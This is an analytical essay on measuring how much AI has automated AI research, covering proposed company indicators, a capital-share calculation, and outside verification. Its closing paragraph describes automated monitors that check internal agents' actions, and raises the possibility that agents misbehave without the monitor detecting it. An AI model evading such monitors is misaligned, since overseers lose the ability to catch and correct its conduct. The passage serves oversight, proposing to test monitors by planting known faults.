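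OpenAI's figure for the share of tasks that needed help would be more useful with a description of the help. We learn much more about an agent's judgement when someone has to tell it that it is working on the wrong question than when someone has to renew an expired password for it. Researchers who run open-world evaluations already record the reason for each intervention, and a company could do the same for a random sample of its tasks.

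### Indicators for a whole research organization

Some signs of automation appear in a company's budget or calendar before anyone rates a task. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Some are experiments or surveys, but a company could collect several others from its ordinary operations. The table lists six of them. Its last column shows which abilities used in a continuing job each one could provide evidence of. That column is an interpretation and not part of the proposal.

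| Indicator | What a company would record | What else could move it | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Share of the week spent on each activity | New company priorities | Task selection |
| Capital's share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Chip prices, larger training runs, waste | None directly |
| High-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed, analysed or recommended the chosen option | Staff who play down AI's role | Task selection, long-horizon judgement |
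| Defects | Errors in AI output, by type of review and date of discovery | Checks that catch people's mistakes more easily than AI's | Taste, long-horizon judgement |
| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Easy exceptions, careless approval | Accountability |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Funding, the job market | None directly |

Software could track researchers' time by classifying what is on their screens, for example as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI or reviewing its output. If people spent less time on code and more on instructing and reviewing, that would be good evidence of automation. If they still spent as much time deciding what to study, AI would probably not have taken over that decision. The software wouldn't record time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and it wouldn't measure mental effort.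 An hour of reviewing an agent's work may be more tiring than an hour of writing code. Employees may also object to having their screens monitored.

Capital's share of spending is much easier to calculate:

capital share = computing costs / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff has a capital share of 60%. If agents replace $10 million worth of staff time and cost $10 million to run, the share rises to 70%. If instead the price of computing goes up by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69% (90/130). Chan and colleagues suggest looking at how the company divides its computing between training and running models, which would help to show whether automation or higher prices raised the share.

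Headcount can mislead too, because the remaining human work may become more valuable as AI takes over more tasks. A company may then hire more researchers just before it needs far fewer. The share of work automated can also be a poor guide to speed. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the last 5% as slowly as before, research can go at most 20 times as fast. Automating the last 5% would remove that limit but raise the measured share by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues give high-level research direction as an example of such a bottleneck. It is also the ability that is hardest to test, and AI could gain it with little change in the measured share.

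The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closer to measuring that ability. Each time a company approved a large training run or divided its computing among teams, the people involved would state whether AI had drafted the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. Their answers would measure AI's influence on the decision but not the decision's quality. A company could later compare the decisions that AI had shaped with those it hadn't, but it makes few decisions of this kind, and managers probably wouldn't choose at random when to ask for AI's advice.

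The record of defects would serve a similar purpose for ordinary work. The company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, note how each was reviewed, and record when anyone found an error. Errors found months later provide evidence about judgement that can't be collected in a quickly graded test. A rise in late discoveries may also mean that people have stopped reading closely, so the company would need to compare work that received the same level of review.

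### Who can check the numbers

Companies hold most of this information and have reasons to distort it. They might overstate how much they have automated to impress investors and customers. Chan and colleagues warn that they might also understate it for fear of government intervention. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but those sources don't show who made a decision or how carefully anyone reviewed it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that outside organizations collect data under a standard procedure, and that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

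The independent checks so far are partial. METR's *Featured Research* lists its review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research, from 8 May 2026, and a report on risks at several frontier developers, from 19 May. Both came out months before Anthropic published its index. METR also notes that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access and computing credits, so although it is an outside evaluator, it depends on their cooperation.

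Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and let them see internal processes, systems and data much as employees can, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. As of early October 2026 this remained a plan, so the 26% figure rested on Anthropic's own account.

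An embedded evaluator could check that figure with fairly little work. She could draw 300 pieces of work at random, have people rate them without seeing the company's ratings, and compare the two sets of ratings. If the true share were 26%, her estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm a large rise since February, but not to distinguish 24% from 28%. She would also need to ask the people involved what they had decided in conversation, and to include work that left few records.

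The evaluator could also examine supervision, which matters more for accountability. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. This supervision may be adequate if the automatic checks are good, but a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor fails to detect misbehaviour. To find out, she could plant known faults among the transcripts and count how many reach a person. She could also pick Claude-led work that later failed and ask who approved it, what that person understood at the time, and what the company changed afterwards.
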